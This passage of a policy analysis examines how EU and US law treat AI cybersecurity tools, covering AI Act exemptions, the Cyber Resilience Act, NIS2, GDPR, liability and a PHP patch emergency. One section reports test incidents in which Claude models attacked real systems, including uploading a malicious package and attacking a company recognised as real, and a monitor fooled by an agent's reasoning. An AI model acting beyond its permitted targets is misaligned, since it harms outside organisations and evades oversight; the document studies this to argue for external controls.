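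Customers who can't wait for an outage to end may remove the protection. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies that had worked around Cloudflare, such as who approved their emergency changes and whether they had a plan to reverse them. A company that forgets to reverse its changes could remain exposed long after its supplier has recovered.

### AI agents that acted on real systems during tests

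In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had disclosed three of them in July. In each test, the model was told to find hidden text on a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

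Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but attacked anyway, treating the company as part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. A research model eventually detected that it was on the real internet and stopped.

Anthropic first saw these incidents mainly as operational failures. It now also attributes them to the models' behaviour, because the models tended to misread evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task even when this could cause harm. In a simulated repeat of one scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

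Such tests are only indirect evidence about defensive products. The testers told the models to attack and removed the public versions' safeguards, whereas a defensive agent may be able to do little more than isolate machines on its owner's network. Tests of attack skills also don't measure the errors that matter most in defence. Happe and colleagues report that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, but this doesn't show how many harmless computers the model would disconnect while defending a network.

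The incidents show that an agent can be wrong about which systems it is allowed to touch, and that a second model may not catch the error. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the agent's reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. Putting the limits in ordinary software outside the agent is safer. *PocketAgents* (2026) proposes a design in which an agent investigates and then files a structured report requesting an action. Separate software checks the request against a list of permitted actions before anything happens. An agent that mistook a hospital's live server for a test machine could still request a wipe, but the software would reject the request if that action wasn't on the list.

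### Official guidance on physical systems and agents

The third premise is weakest where computers control pumps, power grids or production lines. Happe and colleagues point out that even a conventional network scanner, which only looks for weaknesses, can have catastrophic effects in a power plant because the equipment is so delicate. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries warned in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* that false alarms from AI "could cause unnecessary downtime or safety incidents", partly by distracting the people who run the equipment.

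The guidance covers AI in these settings generally, including systems that defend the network. Its main advice to operators is to:

- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved;
- set a level of performance below which the site returns to conventional automation or manual control, and keep staff in practice for that;
- test the AI on separate equipment before connecting it to anything live;
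- find out how many false alarms to expect for each real event;
- send data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection into the control network.

The agencies are especially wary of language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Several security vendors, including Darktrace, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to the document. They may not agree with all of it, but they knew of these concerns when they sold their products to utilities.

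The May 2026 guidance on agents goes further. It advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to require a person's approval for actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, such as resetting a system or deleting important records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The guidance also recommends starting with little autonomy and extending it only as evidence accumulates, with a way to return to an earlier version if the agent misbehaves.

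Read strictly, this advice would rule out much of what vendors sell as autonomous response, since isolating a server has a high impact. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also want an uncertain agent to stop and ask a person, which suits security less well than other work. An agent that processes invoices can stop safely, but if a security agent stops, the attacker carries on, and Rice and colleagues note that an intruder can move between machines in minutes.

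A workable compromise is to let the agent take narrow, temporary actions by itself and require human approval for the rest. At midnight it could cut off the clerk's laptop for fifteen minutes while an analyst looks at the evidence, and reconnect it if nobody confirms the attack. It would need approval to wipe the laptop, disable an account that other programs use, or act on anything connected to a pump. This follows the agencies' suggestion to sort actions by their likely impact and how easily someone can reverse them. The time limit would also give the analyst a reason to answer promptly.

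US exemptions list products by name instead of sorting them by what they do and where they are used. Such a list can't distinguish a firewall that blocks an advertisement from the one, mentioned earlier, that blocks an operator's command to a water pump.

Neither guidance document is binding, and CISA and its partners state that following theirs is voluntary. So an operator that wants faster response or fewer night staff can let an agent isolate a pump's controller without anyone's approval, unless a law forbids it.

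## When a cybersecurity tool counts as a safety component in EU law

The EU's AI Act could make some of this voluntary advice about physical equipment binding. An AI system that works as a safety component of critical infrastructure is high-risk, so people must be able to supervise it. But recital 55, in the Act's preamble, exempts components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". Software that protects a power company's network can therefore stay outside the high-risk class even though the network controls dangerous equipment.

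The recital exempts cybersecurity components only in critical infrastructure. Separate rules determine when medical devices, cars and other regulated products are high-risk, and those rules contain no such exemption.

### Two tests for a safety component

Under the Act, a component is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. The European Parliament and Council spelled out the purpose test in July 2026 and kept the failure test.

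The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, before that change. For infrastructure, they rely on the purpose test. In paragraph 180, the Commission asks whether the AI system directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that could injure people or damage property. Paragraph 184 lists functions that qualify, such as detecting dangerous situations, stopping equipment from starting, and triggering a safe stop. Monitoring alone can be enough. Systems that only inform staff or improve efficiency don't qualify. An assessor should also consider whether a backup would prevent the harm.

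Under paragraph 187, which applies recital 55, a system used solely for cybersecurity is outside the infrastructure category, and a system with no direct safety role can't be a safety component. The Commission's examples include software that detects unauthorized access and software that finds suspicious email addresses and stolen data.

Paragraph 190 further limits the high-risk category for critical infrastructure to AI systems used by organizations that a member state has designated as critical under a 2022 directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a national grid operator and exempt at a small town's waterworks.

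Vendors may not know which of their customers are designated, and the customers don't have to tell them. The Commission replies that vendors can choose to meet the high-risk requirements, and that a designated customer can demand compliance in its contract without saying why. A large grid operator could probably insist on this, but a smaller utility might have to accept the vendor's terms.

### The grid monitor, the honeypot and the anomaly detector

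The draft's examples are more informative than its definitions. One of them is a honeypot, a decoy that attracts attackers so that defenders can study or stop them. Most of the others concern electricity:

| AI system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors the grid's communication networks and alerts security staff to intrusions | No | Solely for cybersecurity, and independent of the systems that control the grid |
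| Honeypot that identifies and neutralizes threats in real time | No | Solely for cybersecurity |
| Detects anomalies while the grid is running, to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | Concerns critical functions |
| Warns the control center of likely outages | No | Only one of several precautions, and takes no action itself |
| Analyzes anomalies in operating data to improve the grid later | No | Only informs staff |
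| Forecasts imbalances on the grid, for example every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to harm |
| Cameras, radar and drone controls that guard a site's perimeter | Yes | Directly protect the infrastructure |

Autonomy doesn't explain these results. The honeypot acts by itself but is outside the class, while the anomaly detector is inside it and only supports people's decisions. The detection method doesn't explain them either, since the network monitor also looks for anomalies.

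The best explanation for the difference is that the network monitor and the honeypot deal with attackers and have no part in running the grid, while the anomaly detector examines how the grid is behaving, and staff may shut equipment down because of what it reports. On this reading, a security tool loses the exemption once its output is used to control physical operations.

That explains the security examples reasonably well, but the others are harder to reconcile with it. The system that warns of outages also examines the grid's behavior, and operators may switch loads in response. The Commission excludes it because other safeguards exist, but doesn't explain why they wouldn't also exist for the detector that supports shutdown decisions. The Commission also accepts that a wrong imbalance forecast could affect the grid's stability, yet finds the link to harm too indirect.

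Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission reaches opposite results from similar reasoning. It classifies a system that recognizes heavy objects on weak bridges as a safety component, even though it notes that managing the bridge doesn't require the system. It says a traffic-flow tool is not a safety component, partly because traffic systems can function without it. Until the Commission resolves this inconsistency, a vendor can cite whichever example suits its product.

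The perimeter cameras are hard to reconcile with paragraph 185, which excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties. Someone who climbs the fence and someone who breaks in over the network are both third parties, yet the cameras count as safety components and the network monitor does not. The Commission could reply that cameras protect the equipment directly, whereas a network intruder still has to get through the control systems to damage anything. That distinction is fair for a monitor that runs apart from those systems, but much weaker for security software installed next to a controller.

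### A defender that can isolate a substation controller

A substation changes the voltage of electricity and directs it through switches called circuit breakers, which staff can operate remotely through a controller. Suppose a designated grid operator uses an AI agent that monitors the substation's network and can disconnect the controller when it detects an attack. The vendor sells the agent only as protection against cyberattacks.

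The vendor has a good case for exemption under the draft. The agent's stated purpose is cybersecurity, and the damage it is meant to prevent would come from third parties. The honeypot example also shows that a tool can act against threats in real time and remain exempt.

But the Commission excluded the network monitor because it only alerted staff and was independent of the systems that control the grid. Neither is true of this agent, which changes what the operator can do. If it wrongly disconnects the controller during a storm, staff may be unable to cut the power to a fallen line from the control room, and someone could touch the line before a crew arrives.

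That danger matters under the failure test, which is still part of the Act's definition even though the draft's list of infrastructure functions leaves it out. The European Parliament and Council also repeated the test in a new paragraph, Article 6(1b), under which AI systems "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety" are safety components. The draft doesn't discuss this paragraph because it predates it.

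The vendor could answer that Article 6(1b) only limits the paragraph before it, which excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, automation and efficiency where safety isn't involved. That reading is plausible, but it doesn't remove the failure test from the general definition. The vendor would then have to rely on recital 55, which can help courts interpret the law's articles but can't override them.

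The agent is better seen as a safety component if a wrong disconnection could realistically endanger people. Recital 55 would still exempt most security software, because most of it can't endanger people by affecting physical equipment. A court could instead read the recital as deliberately exempting all pure cybersecurity tools, and the draft currently leans toward that reading.

The engineering of the site also matters. Many substations have protective relays, devices that open a breaker by themselves when they sense a fault. If the relays keep working after the agent disconnects the controller, a mistake may cause little danger. The two readings therefore differ only for some versions of the product:

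| What the agent does | Result under the draft | Result if the failure test also applies |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts staff and has no connection to the control systems | Outside | Outside |
| Isolates office computers | Outside | Outside |
| Isolates the controller, while independent protection keeps working | Probably outside | Probably outside |
| Isolates the controller, with no adequate backup | Unclear, but the vendor has the stronger case | Inside |
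| Also puts the equipment into a safe state to prevent injury or damage | Inside | Inside |

The word "solely" is also a problem for software that monitors equipment readings. An odd temperature from a transformer may mean that an attacker has forged the data or that the transformer is about to fail. A vendor that advertises the software for detecting both can't say its purpose is solely cybersecurity. The same model is much more likely to be exempt if the vendor advertises it only for detecting attacks, which gives vendors a reason not to advertise a useful safety feature.

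### The provider's stated purpose

The purpose test depends on the vendor's own description, so the European Commission tries to stop vendors from choosing a convenient one. It checks the terms of service against the sales material and looks at how broadly the vendor presents the product. If the vendor offers the product for a wide range of uses and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk ones, the draft treats those uses as part of the product's purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. A vendor that advertises an agent for "any industrial network" would therefore have trouble arguing that safety at a power station was not an intended use.

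The vendor makes the initial assessment before selling the product, and national authorities can dispute it. Even foreseeable misuse by a customer doesn't change the purpose for which the vendor is responsible.

The vendor has less control over the result of the failure test. In its chapter on regulated products, the European Commission explains that this test depends on how the system behaves and what risks it creates. The main evidence is the system's architecture and the ways it can fail. Describing the agent as a cybersecurity tool in its instruction manual doesn't remove the harm a wrong disconnection could cause.

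A customer can also move a product into the high-risk class. If a utility buys security software meant for offices and adapts it to protect people from dangerous equipment, the utility may legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties. The original vendor must then normally supply documentation, technical access and information about known failures. Under the July 2026 amendments, the vendor is exempt from this if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. The utility could then be responsible for the accuracy of a model that it has no right to inspect.

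### Linked agents

Security products increasingly divide their work among several agents. One might flag unusual traffic, another investigate it, and a third disconnect machines. In paragraph 75, the European Commission extends its rule on combined systems to linked agents that together serve an intended high-risk purpose. A vendor can't avoid the high-risk classification by presenting the agent that disconnects machines as a separate product, or by claiming that the others only prepare information.

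Under this rule, three agents that only look for intruders still have a cybersecurity purpose, not a safety purpose, when the Commission considers them together. The result would change if the vendor linked them to an agent that keeps the grid stable. Suppose the security agents flag a sensor as hacked, and the grid agent responds by ignoring the sensor and cutting power to a district. The combined system would then help operate the grid safely, so the vendor could no longer describe all of it as solely for cybersecurity.

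Paragraph 75 fits this case imperfectly, because it mostly refers to outputs that influence decisions about individuals. Its last sentence, on agents, is broad enough to cover infrastructure but requires a shared high-risk purpose, and a utility may connect agents from two vendors who never planned for them to work together. The utility is then the only party that knows what the combination does, and it may have become the provider without realizing it.

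### Cybersecurity parts of regulated products

The other way an AI system can be classed as high-risk is as a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act. These laws cover products such as toys, lifts, medical devices, radio equipment and vehicles.

In paragraph 38 of the draft, the European Commission states that cybersecurity components can be safety components if their failure could endanger people or property. A footnote confirms that the exemption in Recital 55 applies only to critical infrastructure, so it doesn't help a vendor whose tool is used elsewhere.

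The Commission defines failure broadly to include false positives, false negatives, delays, loss of service, and performance that declines over time. These problems are all common in detectors built with machine learning. The danger from a failure has to be more than theoretical, and financial loss or inconvenience isn't enough.

A hospital's infusion pump, which delivers medicine into a patient's vein, might have built-in AI that blocks suspicious commands. If the AI mistakes a nurse's change of dose for an attack, the patient may receive the wrong amount. The AI would probably be a safety component, and because such pumps need outside assessment, it would be high-risk. Antivirus software on the hospital's billing computers would not be high-risk, because those computers aren't medical devices.

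Treating the pump's tool differently from the substation agent is hard to justify. Both can block a legitimate command to dangerous equipment, and the substation serves far more people. Yet only the substation agent's vendor can rely on recital 55. Backups could distinguish the two cases, since a grid has layers of protection and trained operators, whereas a patient may depend on a single pump. But the draft already considers backups in each case, and they aren't a reason to exempt a tool because of its purpose.

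#### Connected radio equipment

The Commission's first known interpretation of these rules was much less favorable to security vendors. According to a repost titled *The European Commission’s assessment of how to define high-risk products* (2024), the news site Euractiv reported in July 2024 on a Commission document about the Radio Equipment Directive, which covers devices that use Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or other radio signals. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that the document classed AI cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices as high-risk, even if manufacturers were allowed to assess their own devices.

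Radio manufacturers can often choose to assess their own products. They need an outside assessment of certain cybersecurity requirements only if they don't fully apply an official technical standard. This caused a dispute over which devices count as needing outside assessment. Inside Privacy's *When is a safety component of radio equipment a high risk AI system*, by lawyers at the firm Covington, sets out two readings. Under the broad reading, a device counts even if its maker can avoid outside assessment by following a standard. Under the narrow reading, it counts only if no standard exists or the maker doesn't follow one.

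Under the broad reading, an AI intrusion detector in a home router or an AI firewall in a smartphone could be high-risk. Under the narrow reading, two identical routers might fall into different classes because only one manufacturer had followed the standard. In its 2026 draft, the Commission again adopted the broad reading, under which a manufacturer's choice of procedure doesn't affect the class.

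The July 2026 amendments probably exclude most of these security components anyway. Under the new Article 6(1c), an outside assessment doesn't count if the product needs it only because of risks other than those to health and safety. The radio rules that can require an outside assessment mostly concern fraud, privacy and harm to networks. Manufacturers may always assess their own equipment for ordinary electrical and physical safety. The exclusion is less certain for an AI feature that connects emergency calls, because its failure could stop someone from getting help.

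The radio rules on cybersecurity are also due to end before the high-risk duties for products begin, because the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 16.2.2026 repealing Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2026) repeals them from 11 December 2027. The 2024 interpretation is therefore a poor guide to how the law will treat routers and phones, but its broad view of self-assessment may still matter for products such as toys, which can endanger their users' health.

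#### Cars

A modern car's brakes, steering and engine exchange messages over an internal network. An AI intrusion detector can look for forged messages, such as a command to brake that didn't come from the driver or the car's own systems. A detector that blocks suspicious messages might stop a genuine braking command by mistake, so it would be a safety component under the failure test, whatever its maker called it.

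A detector that only records suspicious messages is harder to classify. The Commission counts a missed attack as a failure, but it defines endangerment as an increase in hazard. If the detector misses a forged command, the driver is in no more danger than in a car without a detector. This argument could fail if the maker left out another protection because it was relying on the detector. The purpose test might also cover the detector if the maker sold it as a way to prevent crashes.

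The high-risk label has less effect on cars than on medical devices. Vehicle laws are listed in Section B of Annex I, and only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to products in that section. Later vehicle legislation is to impose the duties on data, human oversight and accuracy on carmakers. The European Parliament and Council moved machinery into the same section in July 2026, so industrial robots will be treated similarly.

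### When the rules start

The amended Act confirms the postponed dates of 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated on 21 October 2026, gives the same dates. It also notes that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by then. Developers still don't have official standards for accuracy or robustness.

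A system already on the market before the Act's cut-off date can stay outside the new duties until its design changes significantly. One sale before that date also covers later copies of the same model. This rule is hard to apply to security software, which vendors update constantly. A new list of malicious addresses presumably isn't a significant design change, but replacing the language model inside an agent may well be, since it can drastically change how many attacks the agent misses. According to the European Commission, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

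The guidelines still appear to be in draft. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page still referred readers to "draft Guidelines" and repeated the same grid examples. Even the final version won't bind anyone, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A vendor that relies on the honeypot example today takes some risk, though a national authority would probably hesitate to punish a vendor for following the Commission's published view.

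### Proposals to widen the infrastructure category

The Commission finished its first annual review of the high-risk list the day after it published the draft. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes a summer 2025 consultation that drew 547 responses. Several respondents wanted the infrastructure category to include systems that keep services reliable and continuous, as well as safety components. The Commission promised only to monitor how widely operators use such systems and what harm they cause. Many member states thought it was too early to change the list because the high-risk rules didn't yet apply.

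The proposal would address a real gap, because the current category concerns physical harm. An AI security tool that took a large cloud provider offline would normally fall outside it, even if millions of people lost access to services. The Cloudflare and CrowdStrike outages show how far such failures can spread. But "reliability and continuity" could also cover software that forecasts demand or sorts repair requests, and applying full high-risk duties to all of it would be excessive.

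The Commission could make a narrower change without new legislation. Under the Act, it can add or modify uses within the existing areas if they carry at least as much risk as those already listed. It could add AI security tools that can disconnect or command the equipment controlling essential services, and leave out tools that only raise alerts. For the substation agent, the final guidelines could achieve much of this sooner by stating that the failure test applies to infrastructure and that a tool with direct control over physical equipment isn't "solely" for cybersecurity.

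## Whether other law fills the gap, and whether AI duties would slow defenders

The EU's AI Act leaves most firewalls and malware detectors out of its high-risk class, but the EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, subjects the same products to stricter checks than ordinary software. The CRA is the best evidence for the fifth premise of the case for the exemptions, that other law already covers security products. If that premise is true, the public loses little when AI law exempts them. Otherwise, supporters must rely much more on the fourth premise, that AI duties would slow defenders or inform attackers.

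### Stricter checks for security products

The CRA applies to nearly all hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Its core requirements, reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*, have one part for products and one for manufacturers. Products must, for example, reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and manufacturers must find and fix vulnerabilities for as long as they support the product.

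Somebody has to check that the product complies before it goes on sale, and the class of the product determines who:

| Class | Security products in it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Spam filters, probably, since no list names them | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Antivirus, identity and access management, password managers, systems that collect logs and alerts | The manufacturer if it fully applies an official standard, otherwise an outside body |
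| Important, class II | Firewalls, intrusion detection and prevention | An outside body |

EU legislators put security tools in the stricter classes because a flaw in one can expose other systems. For example, an attacker who takes over a company's firewall may be able to reach everything behind it.

The CRA also avoids a problem with the US lists, which don't define a firewall. It classifies a product by its core functionality, so a firewall needs an outside assessment, but an accounting program with a small built-in firewall does not. The European Union (2025) then published technical descriptions of these categories in a separate regulation.

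Some duties already apply. The reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists the deadlines. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix is available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

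The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties start in December 2027 (Stanislavova, 2026, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). Antivirus vendors can't check their own products without official standards. By August, the standards body ETSI had begun approving 17 of them (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). The first European standard supporting the law came out on 18 November (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*). If the rest are late, many vendors will need outside assessors at the same time.

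The CRA covers only some cloud software. If an antivirus program on a laptop sends files to the vendor's servers for scoring, those servers count as part of the product, because the program couldn't do its job without them. A bot filter that a website buys purely as an online service generally falls outside the CRA.

### What the assessor looks for

The outside body that assesses a firewall examines the documentation, tests samples and later audits how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities, but it checks only cybersecurity. The CRA leaves other safety risks to other product laws, so an assessor would not normally check how often a firewall blocks a legitimate order or whether an identity tool refuses Black applicants more often than white ones.

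One requirement comes closer to covering wrong blocks. A product must minimize its own negative effects on services that other devices or networks provide, and a defensive agent that isolates a payroll server by mistake has such an effect. Legislators were probably thinking of hacked devices that flood other machines with traffic, but the wording isn't limited to them. Even if the requirement does cover wrong blocks, it sets no maximum error rate and doesn't say which actions need a person's approval.

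The CRA's treatment of a classifier that attackers can deceive is less clear. The CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and the 2019 flaw in CylancePROTECT fits that definition well. The main duties would probably require a vendor to fix a published bypass of that kind. Taken literally, though, the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities would keep every learned detector off the market, since all of them are known to miss some altered files. Assessors will presumably accept some evasion, but the CRA doesn't specify how much. It mentions data poisoning and adversarial attacks by name only for high-risk AI systems, and most detectors aren't in that class.

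If a high-risk AI system falls under both the CRA and the AI Act, meeting the CRA's requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the two overlap. This weakens the complaint that high-risk status would duplicate existing duties, at least for cybersecurity.

### Operators and personal data

The NIS2 Directive of 2022 regulates organizations rather than products. It mainly covers medium-sized and large organizations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and banking. They must manage security risks, plan how to keep services running, check their suppliers and report significant incidents. NIS2 also applies to providers of cloud services, so it covers some of the online security services that the CRA leaves out.

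Under NIS2, a grid operator that lets an AI agent isolate a substation controller would have to consider what happens if the agent is wrong. But the directive doesn't specify how much autonomy is acceptable, so an operator that requires approval for every disconnection and one that requires none might both comply.

National governments could be more specific. The CRA stops them from adding cybersecurity requirements for the sale of products it covers, but it lets them set stricter ones for products that NIS2 organizations use. A country worried about agents near substations could therefore act without waiting for the AI Act to change.

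The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the people whose data a tool processes. Recital 49, in its preamble, recognizes network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. An employer can rely on this to scan traffic for intruders, but would have more trouble using it to justify a permanent risk profile of every employee.

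Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that other law authorizes. No security product is exempt by name, but the preamble mentions fraud prevention and the security of a service as purposes for which a law might authorize such decisions. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human review and contest the result.

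So the job applicant whose account was locked the night before a deadline might have a claim in the EU, if losing the chance to apply counts as a significant enough effect. The claim would fail if a person had genuinely taken part in the decision, but courts have examined such involvement closely. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. That year an Amsterdam appeals court found that human involvement had been little more than symbolic when Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud.

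The GDPR also requires organizations to assess risky processing before they start it. A bank that introduces face checks would usually have to do this, but the law doesn't require it to measure how often the software rejects customers in each group.

### Claims after the damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A patient could therefore sue the manufacturer if an infusion pump's security tool blocked a nurse's command and the patient was harmed as a result.

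The locked-out applicant could not claim under the directive, because lost income and discrimination don't count as damage unless they come with one of those other harms. A company whose factory stopped couldn't claim either, since only individuals can.

Companies rely mostly on their contracts, which commonly limit what a software vendor has to pay. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia court in October 2024 over the July outage, saying it had canceled about 7,000 flights and lost more than $500 million. CrowdStrike argued that the contract capped its liability at a small fraction of that. In May 2025 the judge let Delta's claims for gross negligence and computer trespass go ahead. The trespass claim rests partly on Delta's statement that it had turned off automatic updates and received the faulty content anyway.

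Delta had a contract with CrowdStrike and could afford a long lawsuit, but its passengers had no such contract. In 2025, a federal judge in Texas dismissed a suit by passengers because federal airline law barred their claims. The threat of a lawsuit gives vendors only a weak reason to be careful if they would pay for just a small part of the harm.

### Harms that no law covers beforehand

The table sets five kinds of harm against these laws. "Before" means somebody has a duty to prevent the harm, and "after" means the victim may have a claim.

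| Harm | CRA | NIS2 | GDPR | Product Liability Directive | US contract and negligence law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Before | Before, through checks on suppliers | Before, if personal data is at risk | After, for injury or private losses | After, within contract limits |
| Wrong block | Barely | Before, if it threatens an important service | Partly, if it seriously affects a person | Rarely | After, mostly for customers |
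| Biased refusal | No | No | Partly, through risk assessment and Article 22 | No | Rarely |
| Deceived classifier | Partly, with no limit on evasion | Before, in general terms | Before, if personal data is at risk | After, for injury or private losses | Rarely |
| Damaging autonomous action | Partly, with no limit on autonomy | Before, in general terms | Only if it affects a person or their data | After, for injury or private losses | After, mostly for customers |

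Insecure code is the only problem that other laws address thoroughly before harm occurs. Almost no law applies in advance to an ordinary wrong block, such as one that stops an invoice from arriving, which is reasonable because the harm is small. The wrong blocks that matter are those that make somebody lose a job, a benefit or a bank account. In the EU, the GDPR offers real help with these, but it places most of the duties on the organization using the tool. No law in the table requires the vendor of an ordinary security product to measure its false positive rate or compare its errors between groups.

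Other law covers deceived classifiers and damaging autonomous actions only in general terms. An operator must manage its risks but may have no figures to base its decisions on, because its vendor needn't produce any.

The gap is wider in the United States, where Colorado and California have their exemptions. Existing laws cover part of what an AI law would add, since federal law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit and discrimination law prohibits many biased refusals by employers and landlords. But an applicant who doesn't know that software was involved will find it hard to prove discrimination. Colorado's general privacy act doesn't protect the accounts clerk, because it excludes people acting as employees or job applicants. American customers may at least get more secure code from vendors that sell the same product in Europe.

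The fifth premise is therefore largely true of insecure code in the EU. It is much less true of the harms that AI laws mainly address, because a firewall can meet every CRA requirement and still misjudge people.

### Lee's safe harbor

Lee argues for easing the rules with the example of a ransomware attack that locks down a hospital at 2 a.m. The response team has to compare login data from three continents before the next shift.

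Lee proposes a safe harbor that would protect defenders from liability if they meet set conditions. The proposal would move recital 49 of the GDPR from the preamble into the binding text. In the US, it would extend the liability protection in a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, and add a clause on defending networks to any future federal privacy law. Lee also wants the US and the EU to agree on what counts as a valid cybersecurity purpose, and wants companies to document for lawmakers how much time they lose to the current rules.

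Some of this would help, because a company's lawyer can approve a data search more confidently when the permission is in an article rather than a preamble. But it wouldn't change much by itself, because the GDPR's binding text already allows processing for legitimate interests, and its limits on sending data abroad are in a different part of the law. An exemption from AI rules wouldn't affect those limits.

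Lee is right that lawmakers need measurements. Nobody seems to have published a case in which a duty under an AI law delayed the response to an attack. Most of those duties haven't taken effect, so the lack of cases isn't strong evidence either way.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Defenders recently had to act fast after fixes came out for two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Under certain conditions, the flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

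The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, but nobody could show how to exploit it, and every proposed fix risked breaking other software. The security team, which decided by consensus, couldn't agree on a fix. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP with help from AI, reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Fixing it became the top priority, and the project released the patches on 21 October, 71 days after the reports.

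The last few days went less smoothly:

- On 17 October somebody first tried to exploit the flaws, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.
- On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), an advisory from the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, told organizations to prepare to patch at once and consider disconnecting applications that they couldn't patch.
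- On 21 October the patches came out, and mass activity by attackers began shortly afterwards.
- By 28 October the US agency CISA had confirmed attacks on both flaws and given federal agencies until that Thursday to act, as Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*, reported.

The widespread break-ins many people feared did not happen immediately. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, explains that the largest hosting companies had received the patches early and that the flaws were hard to exploit. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* likewise reported confirmed attacks but not mass ones. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking in December whether defenders had overreacted.

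The episode supports the claim that hours can matter, because once a patch is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack any site that hasn't installed it. The episode also shows AI helping defenders. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That may be true, but the attempts on 17 October mean that somebody else either found the flaws independently or obtained the details early.

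The PHP case gives much less support to the claim that legal duties cause the delay. The PHP Foundation blames the long stall before August on its own decision process and a lack of resources. Since July, the team had also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. It uses AI to sort reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. More staff would probably have sped up the fix more than any exemption could.

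### Which duties would delay a response

A duty slows the response to an attack only if somebody has to fulfil it while the attack is under way. Most AI duties apply earlier or later:

| Duty | When the work happens | Effect on the response |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model before release | Before customers receive it | None for the installed version, but a new version arrives later |
| Log the software's actions | Automatically, as it acts | Negligible |
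| Let a person stop or reverse an action | Mostly while developers build the product | None unless somebody steps in |
| Tell people that the tool is in use | Once, in advance | None |
| Explain an adverse decision and offer a review | Afterwards | None for the first block, though it takes staff time later |
| Obtain approval for each action | During the attack | Minutes or hours |

Andrew Cormack, then chief regulatory adviser at Jisc, which runs the network for Britain's universities, reached a similar conclusion in Jisc's *Does the AI Act allow automated network defence?* He was writing in June 2022 about a draft of the Act. The draft followed European product safety law in mainly regulating how companies develop a product, so nearly all its duties fell on providers, and users mainly had to follow the instructions. Cormack therefore argued that the Act could not slow a response, even in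 principle. The duties on human oversight and logging might even help, because a team can automate more safely if it can see what the software is doing and stop it.

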